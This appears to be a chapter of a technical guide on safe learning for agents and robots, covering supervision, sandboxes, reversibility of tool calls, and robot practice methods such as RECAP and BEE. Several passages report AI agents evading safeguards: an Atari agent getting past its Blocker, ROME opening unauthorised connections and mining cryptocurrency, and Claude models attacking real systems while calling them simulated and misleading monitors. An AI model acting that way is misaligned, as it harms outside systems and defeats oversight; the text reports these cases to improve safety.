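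The Blocker failed in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level, which earned it more points than going on. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, a position the Blocker didn't classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and trained the Blocker again. This reduced the death rate to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision. At that rate, the agent would still die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

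The failure matters beyond Atari because an agent that gets more reward by getting actions past its supervisor will tend to find the supervisor's mistakes, just as a policy trained in a simulator finds the simulator's errors.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them, but those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this happened because the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

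The time a person has to spend is

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of the catastrophe, at 0.8 seconds per frame and an average of one example every 166 frames. If the agent had already learned to avoid the catastrophe and attempted it only about once in 100,000 frames, collecting the same number would take 110 days without a break. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every kind of fall. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a person a year or more, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take two and a half years.

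Supervision therefore takes the most human labor when disasters are rare, which is also when the agent looks safest. The games were also an easy case because the person could always prevent the catastrophe at the last moment. A supervisor who has to step in hundreds of frames earlier needs to understand the task much better.

### Recent experiments

Newer experiments test whether agents can choose the right moments to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. Each agent had mastered a set of training tasks, then faced unfamiliar ones and could ask an expert it had never worked with. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for using the expert's time.

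No method performed best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking the supervisor at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In 10 environments, simple measures of the agent's confidence in its action did better than a dedicated detector of unfamiliar situations. In the harder environments, most methods did much worse than a near-optimal rule that the researchers found by training directly on the test tasks.

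These results are discouraging for the theory above, which depends on recognising unfamiliar situations. But they don't justify asking at random where mistakes are irreversible, because the score measures average performance, and an agent that asks on a random half of its steps takes half of the dangerous steps without help.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested alerts with 20 people who each supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor site. The robot learned when to alert its supervisor through offline reinforcement learning on simulated missions. During training, it also learned to predict whether it would make progress alone and whether a person's help would improve matters. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions while also checking objects the robot had detected. The table gives the averages.

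| Measure | No alerts | Alerts from fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned alerts were fewer but more useful, and they reduced the participants' workload. More than a third of the learned alerts still brought no measurable benefit.

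The experiment rewarded exploration, and its rule for asking would need to change where safety matters. The learned policy asked for help less often when it predicted that the person's help would be of little use. That makes sense for a robot that is merely stuck, but a robot facing a danger its supervisor can't handle should stop instead of carrying on alone.

### When the supervisor is wrong, slow or distracted

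The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues are relative to the supervisor's performance. If the supervisor would cause a disaster in one run out of ten, an agent with almost no regret will do so about as often. Plaut and colleagues think that dangerous applications need a supervisor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such person exists. This condition is hard to meet in medicine. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, critical care physicians working alone chose an optimal treatment in fewer than half of their decisions.

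Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor watching for trouble may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. It is therefore safer for the agent to ask a supervisor "What would you do?" than "May I do this?" For example, an experienced operator can place a glass safely without being able to tell whether an odd twelve-step plan for placing it would work.

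Supervisors also need time to react. If a supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to judge a situation, as in the Atari experiment, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time. An agent should therefore ask early, while it can still wait safely. A robot arm can often hold a glass still until the operator answers, but a car on a motorway can't just stop, so it needs a fallback policy to follow until an answer arrives or if none comes.

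Attention is harder to guarantee. Suppose the arm proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps and the operator catches 90% of these proposals. Over 10,000 steps, the arm would make about ten, and the operator would have only a 35% chance of catching them all. To raise that chance to 99%, the operator would have to catch 99.9% of dangerous proposals. Frequent false alarms make this less likely because people start to ignore alerts. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the alerts from fixed rules led to no useful intervention.

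One response is to have another program do the watching. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a program to decide when to step in on robots and how to correct them, while a person can still take over in an emergency. This saves labour, but the program could have the same weakness as the Blocker in *Road Runner*. It also leaves the person with long periods when nothing happens.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and models how carefully a person should check an AI system's work, when to take control, and when to give it back. Taking control doesn't remove the risk, because the person may still accept a wrong suggestion from the system.

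An owner can measure a supervisor's attention by having the agent occasionally propose a dangerous action that the machine will not carry out. If the supervisor catches every one, the 3/n rule gives a likely upper limit on how often they miss such proposals. The tests should come at unpredictable times, including the end of a long shift.

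## Training software agents that can change real systems

Engineers can copy most of what a software agent acts on, so they can easily let it practise where its dangerous actions do no harm. A language-model agent uses tools to read files, run code, query databases, use websites and send messages. It can use them thousands of times in a copied system without damaging the real one. But the same tools work on the real system, where a single call can delete a database, email a customer, buy something or publish a private file.

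### How these agents learn by acting

In the usual method, the agent attempts the same task several times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the environment. A program called a *verifier* scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on code the agent wrote. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. An attempt that scored r gets the weight

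(r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

If all the attempts get the same score, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends leaving out tasks that are much too hard or too easy and using groups of at least 16 attempts, which reduces the 66% to 44% or less.

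A software agent's attempts take far less time than a robot's. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on how a team at Alibaba trained an agent called ROME, describes a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and reset each with a single command. If an agent needs 20,000 attempts of ten minutes each, running them one after another would take 139 days. With 1,000 sandboxes and an update after every 1,000 attempts, they would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, plus the time for 20 updates.

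Running many thousands of attempts on a live system would multiply the damage from an agent's mistakes. If the agent made 20,000 attempts in one afternoon and mistakenly deleted a customer's account in 1% of them, it would delete 200 accounts.

### From copies to the live system

Verma therefore insists that an agent that can take real actions must train on a copy of the system. The example is an agent that talks to a user and then carries out a task on a website, such as changing a postal address. The table shows where the agent may act at each stage.

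| Stage | Where the agent acts | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Nowhere, it learns from recorded runs | None | No |
| Learning from preferences | Nowhere, it learns from records and a checker's verdicts | None | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or mock services | None | No |
| Staging test | Dry run | None | Possibly |
| Live use | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

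The first two stages use data that others have produced. The agent first learns to write valid tool calls through behaviour cloning, because without them the verifier would have nothing to score. In preference training, it then learns from pairs of actions taken on the same page, where a checker passed one action and failed the other. Verma advises against comparing whole runs, because a failed run usually contains many good actions and one bad one. Verma puts preference training before reinforcement learning because an agent that practises for reward may otherwise abandon a safety rule to complete a few more tasks.

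In the third stage, the agent practises on mock services. *Let It Flow* describes simulated file and billing systems, and a mock shop with a real product catalogue where an agent can search, choose and place orders. Other language models play the customers. As with a learned world model, the agent may learn to exploit mistakes in the mock services.

An agent may also exploit the verifier. If the verifier checks only that the agent submitted a form, the agent can earn full reward for submitting a form with the wrong address. Verma recommends giving credit only if the agent reached the right page, entered the right values and left the system in the intended final state.

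In a dry run, the system reports what an action would have done but doesn't carry it out. This can reveal problems that the mock services hid, but the live software may still differ from the software used in training. Verma warns, for example, that a live server may not be able to read the agent's tool calls if it expects a different format, and recommends following one real request from start to finish before release.

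A rate limit on the live system restricts how much harm the agent can do before anyone notices. If the agent can send 20 emails an hour and someone checks the log every four hours, at most 80 wrong emails go out between checks. Where even one mistake is too many, a person has to confirm the action first. Verma's stages are practical advice, and no experiment compares their order with another. But the case for keeping exploration off live systems is strong, since the agent will try actions nobody anticipated.

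### Snapshots and branches

Even in a sandbox, one bad command can waste a long attempt. A *snapshot* saves the state of the environment so that the agent can restore it later with a *rollback*. The agent can also start several *branches* from the same snapshot and try a different action in each.

In *PLANARIAN*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that saves the files and running programs in an agent's sandbox, including the programs' memory. It usually saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and does much of this work while the agent waits for the language model's next reply. The researchers measured how much time the system added to three sets of recorded tasks when it took a snapshot after every tool call or database request.

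| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by saving a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks | 3% | Not tested |

A rollback returns the environment to an earlier state but keeps the agent's record of what went wrong, so the agent can try something else. In a version of *Mario*, an agent that could roll back scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. Taking snapshots without allowing rollbacks also raised scores somewhat, perhaps by changing the games' timing, so rollback may not account for the whole gain.

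Branching is slow if each branch requires restarting a program that takes minutes to start. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the restart by copying the program while it runs. The branches share the program's memory, and the system duplicates a piece only when a branch changes it. With a chip-design program, this cut the time to create a branch from 86.5 to 1.03 seconds on one design, and from 185.7 to 3.0 seconds on a larger one. For the first design, creating 1,000 branches one after another would take about 17 minutes instead of 24 hours.

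Sharing also saves memory. Six branches of the larger design used 40.9 gigabytes instead of 62.4 after some work in each. In a separate test, in which a program repaired errors in chip layouts, ten rounds on the slowest design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7, while small designs ran about twice as fast. These times exclude the language model, so a complete agent would speed up by a smaller factor.

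Easy rollback makes many mistakes recoverable during training, but it may also teach bad habits, because an agent that can always undo a command has little reason to check it first. If the live system has no rollback, the agent should probably do its final practice without it too.

### What a snapshot can't restore

Planarian can't take a snapshot of someone else's computer, so when the agent changes data on an outside service, Planarian prepares an action that would reverse the change. Before a database update, for example, it saves the old rows. To roll back, it applies these actions from newest to oldest. It refuses any request that it can't reverse. The prototype handles only database commands. A new branch can't use a service that doesn't support branching itself, because the new branch's changes would interfere with those of the original.

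Some effects have no reversing action. Deleting a sent message doesn't make its readers forget it, and a refund doesn't undo what the seller did after receiving the money. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say that exact restoration has three requirements:

- someone or something has saved the earlier state in full
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can put that state back without anyone else's help
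- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

They propose five classes of action, each with a suggested rule for agents.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements are met | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
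| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can reverse or make up for the effect | Never act on its own |

The scheme classifies each call by its worst effect and treats an unfamiliar tool as R4. The next table applies it to six everyday calls. The classes for the first five calls come from Waghmare and Sufi's list of tools, and the sixth follows from their rule about sending content to outsiders.

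| Tool call | Class | What the tests or rules show |
|---|---|---|
| Read rows from a database | R0 | Reading left the data unchanged |
| Save a change to a project's version history | R1 | The standard undo worked, except when the project was in the middle of merging two versions |
| Create a database table | R2 | Deleting the table sometimes left an empty internal table behind |
| Close a browser tab | R3 | Reopening the tab restored some unsaved drafts but not others, depending on the browser and the type of text box |
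| Change rows in a database | R4 | The database's own undo no longer worked, but putting back saved values did |
| Email a customer | R4 | The customer may already have read it |

Preparation can change a mistake's class, as in the fifth call. If the system saves the old values before the update, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the new ones, the owner can treat the call as R1. A purchase could be R2 if the seller gives refunds for a known fee and the purchase has no other lasting effects.

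Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Planarian's guarantee assumes nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, which is easy to arrange in a sandbox but often not the case in a company's live database.

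Waghmare and Sufi's list covers 536 tools. Of these, 203 have some effect, and 115 of those 203 are R4. The classes are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the list, and 67 were higher.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied approval rules based on the classes to recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, these rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before any change, so the classes don't reduce interruptions. In 29 other runs, an attack had led the agent to take a harmful action. The class-based rules would have required approval before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out, which the simple rule doesn't do.

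### Inferring safety rules from warnings

Someone has to know what a tool does before they can classify it. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether an agent could work out what is dangerous from much less information. In the method, EPO-Safe, a language model plans a series of actions, then learns how much reward it earned and gets an unexplained warning for each dangerous step. After several episodes, it writes rules that would explain the warnings and follows those rules in the next round. The model itself doesn't change, so everything it has learned is in the written rules, which a person can read.

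Five of the tests were small grid worlds in which the visible reward left out some of the harm, while a hidden score counted that harm. Each run had three rounds of three episodes. The table gives the median hidden score in the last round over three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the agent should avoid | Learning from reward and warnings | Learning from reward alone | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
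| Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Disabling its own off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Breaking a rule when no supervisor is present | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Going the wrong way round a race track | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Taking an item that makes its later actions random | 44 | 44 | −4 |

Agents that received warnings usually became safe within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 episodes according to Gallego. One wrote that certain squares were "directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous". The third test was harder, since the fully safe route scores 41. The method also worked in five written scenarios about tasks such as moving a database, and both models tested there received no more warnings by the second round.

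In two of the five grid worlds, learning from reward alone left the agent worse off than not learning, because it wrote rules that justified the harmful shortcut. With a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, this happened only on the race track, and the median fell to 12 instead of −10. An engineer who lets an agent revise its own instructions should therefore give it some evidence about harm as well as success.

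That evidence has to come from someone or something that recognises danger. In the experiments, a program calculated the warnings from the hidden score, so they were immediate and never missed a dangerous step. Gallego suggests that in practice human reviewers or automatic monitors could supply them, and argues that noticing harm is easier than writing a rule to prevent it. This is plausible, because a reviewer can see that a box is stuck without knowing which push caused the problem. But if the reviewer doesn't recognise a harm, the agent gets no warning and may conclude that the action is safe.

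Gallego tested the effect of false alarms but not of missed dangers. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the test with the absent supervisor. One agent decided to count an action as dangerous only if it led to warnings in at least two episodes. Over three episodes, a harmless action would meet this condition less than 1% of the time if the false alarm rate were 5%, but half the time if it were 50%.

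The agent usually has to do something dangerous before it gets a warning, so this kind of learning should happen in a sandbox. The agent's owner can then check the written rules before the agent uses them on a live system.

### Unauthorised actions during training

A sandbox protects outside systems only if it is isolated, and Alibaba's team found that theirs was not. According to *Let It Flow*, a firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where ROME was training. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. They then compared the alert times with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

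The agent had tried to reach internal systems, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were neither requested in the tasks nor needed to complete them. The team attributes the behaviour to side effects of tool use during reinforcement learning. Their account is good evidence that an agent can do such things without instructions, but they don't report how often this happened or any experiment that isolates the cause. The team responded by creating training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

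The first warning came from the company's ordinary network security, and the training curves had shown no sign of a problem. Anyone training an agent that can run code should therefore have someone monitor network traffic and hardware use as well as the reward.

### Tests with an accidental internet connection

Other isolation failures happened during evaluations of models that were already at least partly trained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The report followed OpenAI's disclosure that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the first three from a test by the UK AI Security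 Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions but had deliberately been given internet access.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of all four incidents. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found no other case as serious.

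In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault, because they misread evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

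Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they did or had goals beyond the exercise. This is the developer's own account, but Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside evaluator, wide access to investigate independently.

Anthropic's assessment also suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that its surroundings weren't real. Most of these episodes involved computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable because of a fault, so the model tried other ways to finish. Such behaviour became less common as training went on. Anthropic did not find a single cause for what happened in the incidents.

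One remedy is to include impossible tasks in training and reward the agent only for stopping and accepting failure. Anthropic found that more training of this general kind, aimed at teaching appropriate limits, reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the test was simulated.

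An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a program that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, in which the model said that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. At least one monitor should therefore assess an agent by its actions alone.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Before each run, an operator should check from inside the sandbox that it can't reach the internet, rather than rely on a statement to that effect in the agent's instructions.

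## Adding limited practice on real machines to recorded data

A software agent can practise in a copy of the system it will use, but nobody can copy a kitchen or a factory floor exactly. Some of a robot's errors therefore appear only on the real machine. Many robot systems now learn mostly from recordings and then practise for a few hours or days on the job.

One experiment illustrates why robots need both demonstrations and practice. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to hang a soft snack packet on a rack by the hole in its wrapper. A policy cloned from demonstrations never succeeded in 60 trials. Two methods that practised without starting from this policy also never succeeded, although an operator controlled the robot more than 90% of the time. When the robot started from the cloned policy and practised for 90 more episodes, many with human corrections, it succeeded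 85% of the time.

Demonstrations supply movements that trial and error would take far too long to find. Practice then reveals the policy's own mistakes, as in DAgger.

The starting policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write that improving such models through reinforcement learning while they are in use has "recently become practical at scale".

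### Why performance can fall when practice begins

Practice can make a policy worse before improving it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the cloned policy plugged in a phone charger in 90% of trials. Its success rate fell to 58% after practice with an existing method called RLT and to 63% after practice with DAgger. With about three times as much practice, RLT reached 97%.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) attributes such drops to the difference between the recorded data and what the robot now experiences. A learner that trains only on its new experience adjusts its value estimates to fit those few situations, which can make its estimates for all other situations less accurate. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found this pattern in failed runs, where errors on the old data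 grew very large. A policy that follows these inaccurate estimates can lead the robot into even less familiar situations, where the estimates are even worse.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested the causes separately on simulated robots trained with conservative Q-learning. When they stopped mixing recorded data into the training batches, performance often collapsed at the start of practice. Keeping conservative Q-learning's full pessimism about untried actions tended to lower the final success rate. Several other remedies did not reliably prevent the collapse, including collecting data before the first update and adding a penalty that slowed changes in value estimates.

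Their own method works without the old data. It keeps the policy close to its starting point at first and then gradually releases it. In the ideal case, as in Safe-Support Q-Learning, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

π₀(a|s) × exp(Q(s,a)/β)

where π₀ is the policy learned from records and β falls steadily to zero. Suppose the starting policy chooses an unusual action 10% of the time, and the learner wrongly rates it 1 point above the only alternative. With β = 2, the new policy chooses it 15% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. A large β early on therefore limits the effect of a bad estimate until practice has had a chance to correct it.

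Across six simulated tasks, this approach greatly reduced the early collapse and gave the best average final success rate. It helps most when the starting policy is good, because staying close to a poor policy for long prolongs its poor results.

The drop in performance may be short. In 24 simulated runs described in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), half the learners returned to their starting level within about 12,000 steps, and all did within 38,000. A robot that acts 30 times a second takes 12,000 steps in under seven minutes, but a program that sets a patient's dose every four hours would need five and a half years of treatment in total across its patients. The paper suggests keeping the old policy as a fallback during this period, which is also how SOOPER protects its learner.

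### Small corrections to a frozen policy

On real robots, developers often leave the cloned policy unchanged and train a small second network to adjust its actions. In FIND, the system that Fang and colleagues built, the robot carries out

base action + α × correction

where α limits the size of the correction. The correction starts at zero, so on its first attempt the robot does exactly what the cloned policy would do. Ten value estimates then judge each proposed correction, and the robot uses it only if their average predicts enough improvement. Each training batch also mixes demonstrations with new experience. Without the check on corrections, the robot improved much less.

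If α limits corrections to one centimetre, the glass-stacking arm can fix a grip that is slightly off, but it can't learn a completely different way of stacking. The limit also doesn't guarantee safety, since a one-centimetre error may knock over the stack.

### RECAP: learning which actions beat expectations

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, report the largest of the experiments described here. They work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, and their method, RECAP, improves a vision-language-action model as follows:

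1. The model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks, then on demonstrations of the task at hand.
2. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, the *value function*, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. A failure counts as a very long delay.
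4. The value function labels each recorded action as good or bad. The model then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input.

Developers can repeat steps 2 to 4. When the robot is in use, they set the label to "good", so the model produces the kind of action that was labeled "good" in training.

The label depends on the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better things went than expected:

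predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after

Suppose the robot is predicted to need 3,000 more steps. It acts for 50 steps, which take one second, and the prediction falls to 2,900. The advantage is 3,000 − 50 − 2,900 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps. If the prediction had fallen only to 2,980, the advantage would be −30. The team usually set the cut-off for a good label so that about 40% of the practice data counted as good, rather than setting it at zero. They lowered that share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot.

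RECAP trains the model on bad actions too, whereas methods that give such actions little weight largely discard them. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with one of these weighting methods and with a version of PPO, using the same data. The robot folded far fewer items per hour with either alternative than with RECAP.

Amin and colleagues treat every expert correction as good, which assumes that the experts correct well. They use corrections mainly for large mistakes, because taking over from the robot disrupts the task and even skilled operators find it hard to improve details such as speed. The robot improves those details through its own attempts.

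The table compares the final robots with the same model after demonstrations only. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Fold 11 kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
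| Make a double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble and label boxes in a factory | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections in each | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, though for boxes the rate was about 90% on some individual stages. Much of the gain in throughput must have come from speed, because cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, raises successes by only an eighth. The robots also ran for long periods, including 13 hours making espresso.

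For boxes, throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, so throughput can drop early even when robots practice in batches. If every box attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, one round would take 160 robot-hours, or about 53 hours on each of three robots.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to a mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this needed no human corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred. The two also differ on whether the 600 box episodes were the robot's own attempts or demonstrations. These discrepancies make it harder to tell how much the robot learned without help, though they don't affect the success rates.

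RECAP still relies on people to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It explores little, mostly through the normal variation in the robot's actions. That is enough when the cloned policy is already reasonable and the usual failure is harmless, such as a badly folded shirt. The results don't show how to practise a task in which failures could injure people.

### Practising without resets

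To reduce manual resets, *Leave No Trace*, a 2017 method by Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, trained one policy to do the task and another to return to the start. The robot could also use the reset policy's value estimates to abandon an attempt before it reached a state from which it couldn't return.

Fang and colleagues object that putting scattered objects back can be harder than the task itself. FIND instead lets the robot practise whichever task the current scene allows. If the cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. FIND's eight tasks form four reversible pairs: putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug and taking it down.

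A general-purpose AI model identifies which tasks from this fixed list are possible in the scene. FIND then gives each one a weight of 1 minus its success rate over the last 20 attempts, with a small minimum. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 60% and 50% of the time, it chooses them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. After the attempt, the AI model compares pictures from before and after to determine whether the robot succeeded. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, it was right every time.

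The robot started with 50 demonstrations of each task. Its average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9% over five separate training runs. People judged 20 attempts per task after each run. A version that didn't favour the weaker tasks improved much less.

In the six-hour run mentioned earlier, a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times in 456 episodes:

- 21 times because an object had landed in an awkward position
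- 7 times because objects were hard to separate
- twice because an object was out of reach.

The robot needed help once every 12 minutes on average, and its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. One person could probably look after several such robots but couldn't leave them overnight. Most of the situations where the robot needed help were rare in the training data, so recordings of recovery would probably have helped here too. The approach also requires tasks that can be reversed, which rules out cracking eggs, for example.

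### Learning from human corrections

BEE, the method behind the snack-packet result, needs a person to watch throughout practice and take over when the robot is about to fail in a way it can't recover from. It also adds corrections to a frozen model, but it treats the person's actions as evidence of where the robot has room to vary its actions.

A *correction model* predicts what the operator would do and how much the operator's corrections vary in each direction of movement. The learner then looks for higher reward while trying to satisfy

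(1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)²/σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where D is the number of directions, aᵢ is the robot's movement in direction i, hᵢ is the operator's predicted movement, and σᵢ is the spread of the operator's corrections. The 0.3 comes from the phone-charging task. A difference of 1 degree adds 1 to the sum for a joint with a spread of 1 degree, but only 0.11 for a joint with a spread of 3 degrees. The robot thus follows the operator closely where the operator is consistent and has more freedom elsewhere. When Zhao and colleagues measured the spread, it differed by a factor of about three between joints.

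The table compares BEE with RLT, which uses human corrections without this distinction. Both had the same amount of robot data.

| Task | Success: cloned policy | Success: RLT | Success: BEE | Human control in practice: RLT | Human control in practice: BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hang a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
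| Align a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |

These are strong results for 90 episodes per task, but each success rate comes from only 60 trials. By the 3/n rule, even the perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%. For the charger and the cloth, the trials covered only the final, precise phase of the task. The operator also controlled the robot for almost two-thirds of the cloth practice, so BEE saved much less labour on that task.

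### Releasing a new policy in stages

A policy that did well during practice can still fail in regular use, so its owner should release it in stages and decide beforehand what will stop the release. Each stage should test one fixed version. This is easy with RECAP, which updates the model only between batches. An owner whose robot learns continuously should freeze a copy of the policy and test that.

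Suppose a new policy for the glass-stacking arm might make the serious error of driving the gripper into the tabletop. Each attempt takes a minute, including the reset. The table shows one possible plan, which uses the 3/n rule to calculate the number of attempts.

| Stage | What the new policy controls | Attempts without the error | What they show with 95% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
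| Silent running | Nothing | 300 | It proposes the error in less than 1% of attempts | 5 hours |
| Supervised trial | One arm, with an operator ready to stop it | 3,000 | It makes the error less than once in 1,000 attempts | 50 hours |
| Wider use | Ten arms, with regular checks | 30,000 | It makes the error less than once in 10,000 attempts | 50 hours |

In silent running, the new policy receives the same camera images as the current one and proposes actions, but the arm ignores them. This reveals obvious mistakes without risk. It can't show where the new policy's own actions would lead, because the old policy still decides what happens next, so the supervised trial tests that. If the operator has to prevent an error during the trial, that counts as a failure.

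The stages limit the damage from a bad policy. If the policy makes the error once in 100 attempts, the error will show up in the supervised trial after 100 attempts on average and damage at most one gripper. Ten arms running the same policy would together make the error about six times an hour.

These tests also reject many good policies. A policy that makes the error once in 10,000 attempts has a 74% chance of passing the supervised trial, but only a 5% chance of completing the last stage without a failure. For a 74% chance of completing the last stage, its error rate would have to be one in 100,000.

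After a failure, the owner should fix the cause and restart the count. Repeated trials make it more likely that a bad policy will pass by luck. If a team submits ten versions that each make the error once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the supervised trial of 3,000 attempts. To keep this chance below 5%, the team would need about 5,300 attempts per version.

The stopping rule should depend on the kind of error:

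- After an irreversible error, or one that nearly happened, every machine stops at once.
- After a costly error, the new policy stops and the old one takes over until someone finds the cause.
- Recoverable errors need a limit. If the old policy breaks 20 tumblers per 1,000 attempts, the owner might stop the new one when it breaks 20 in a block of 500. A policy no worse than the old one would do this in only about one block in 300.

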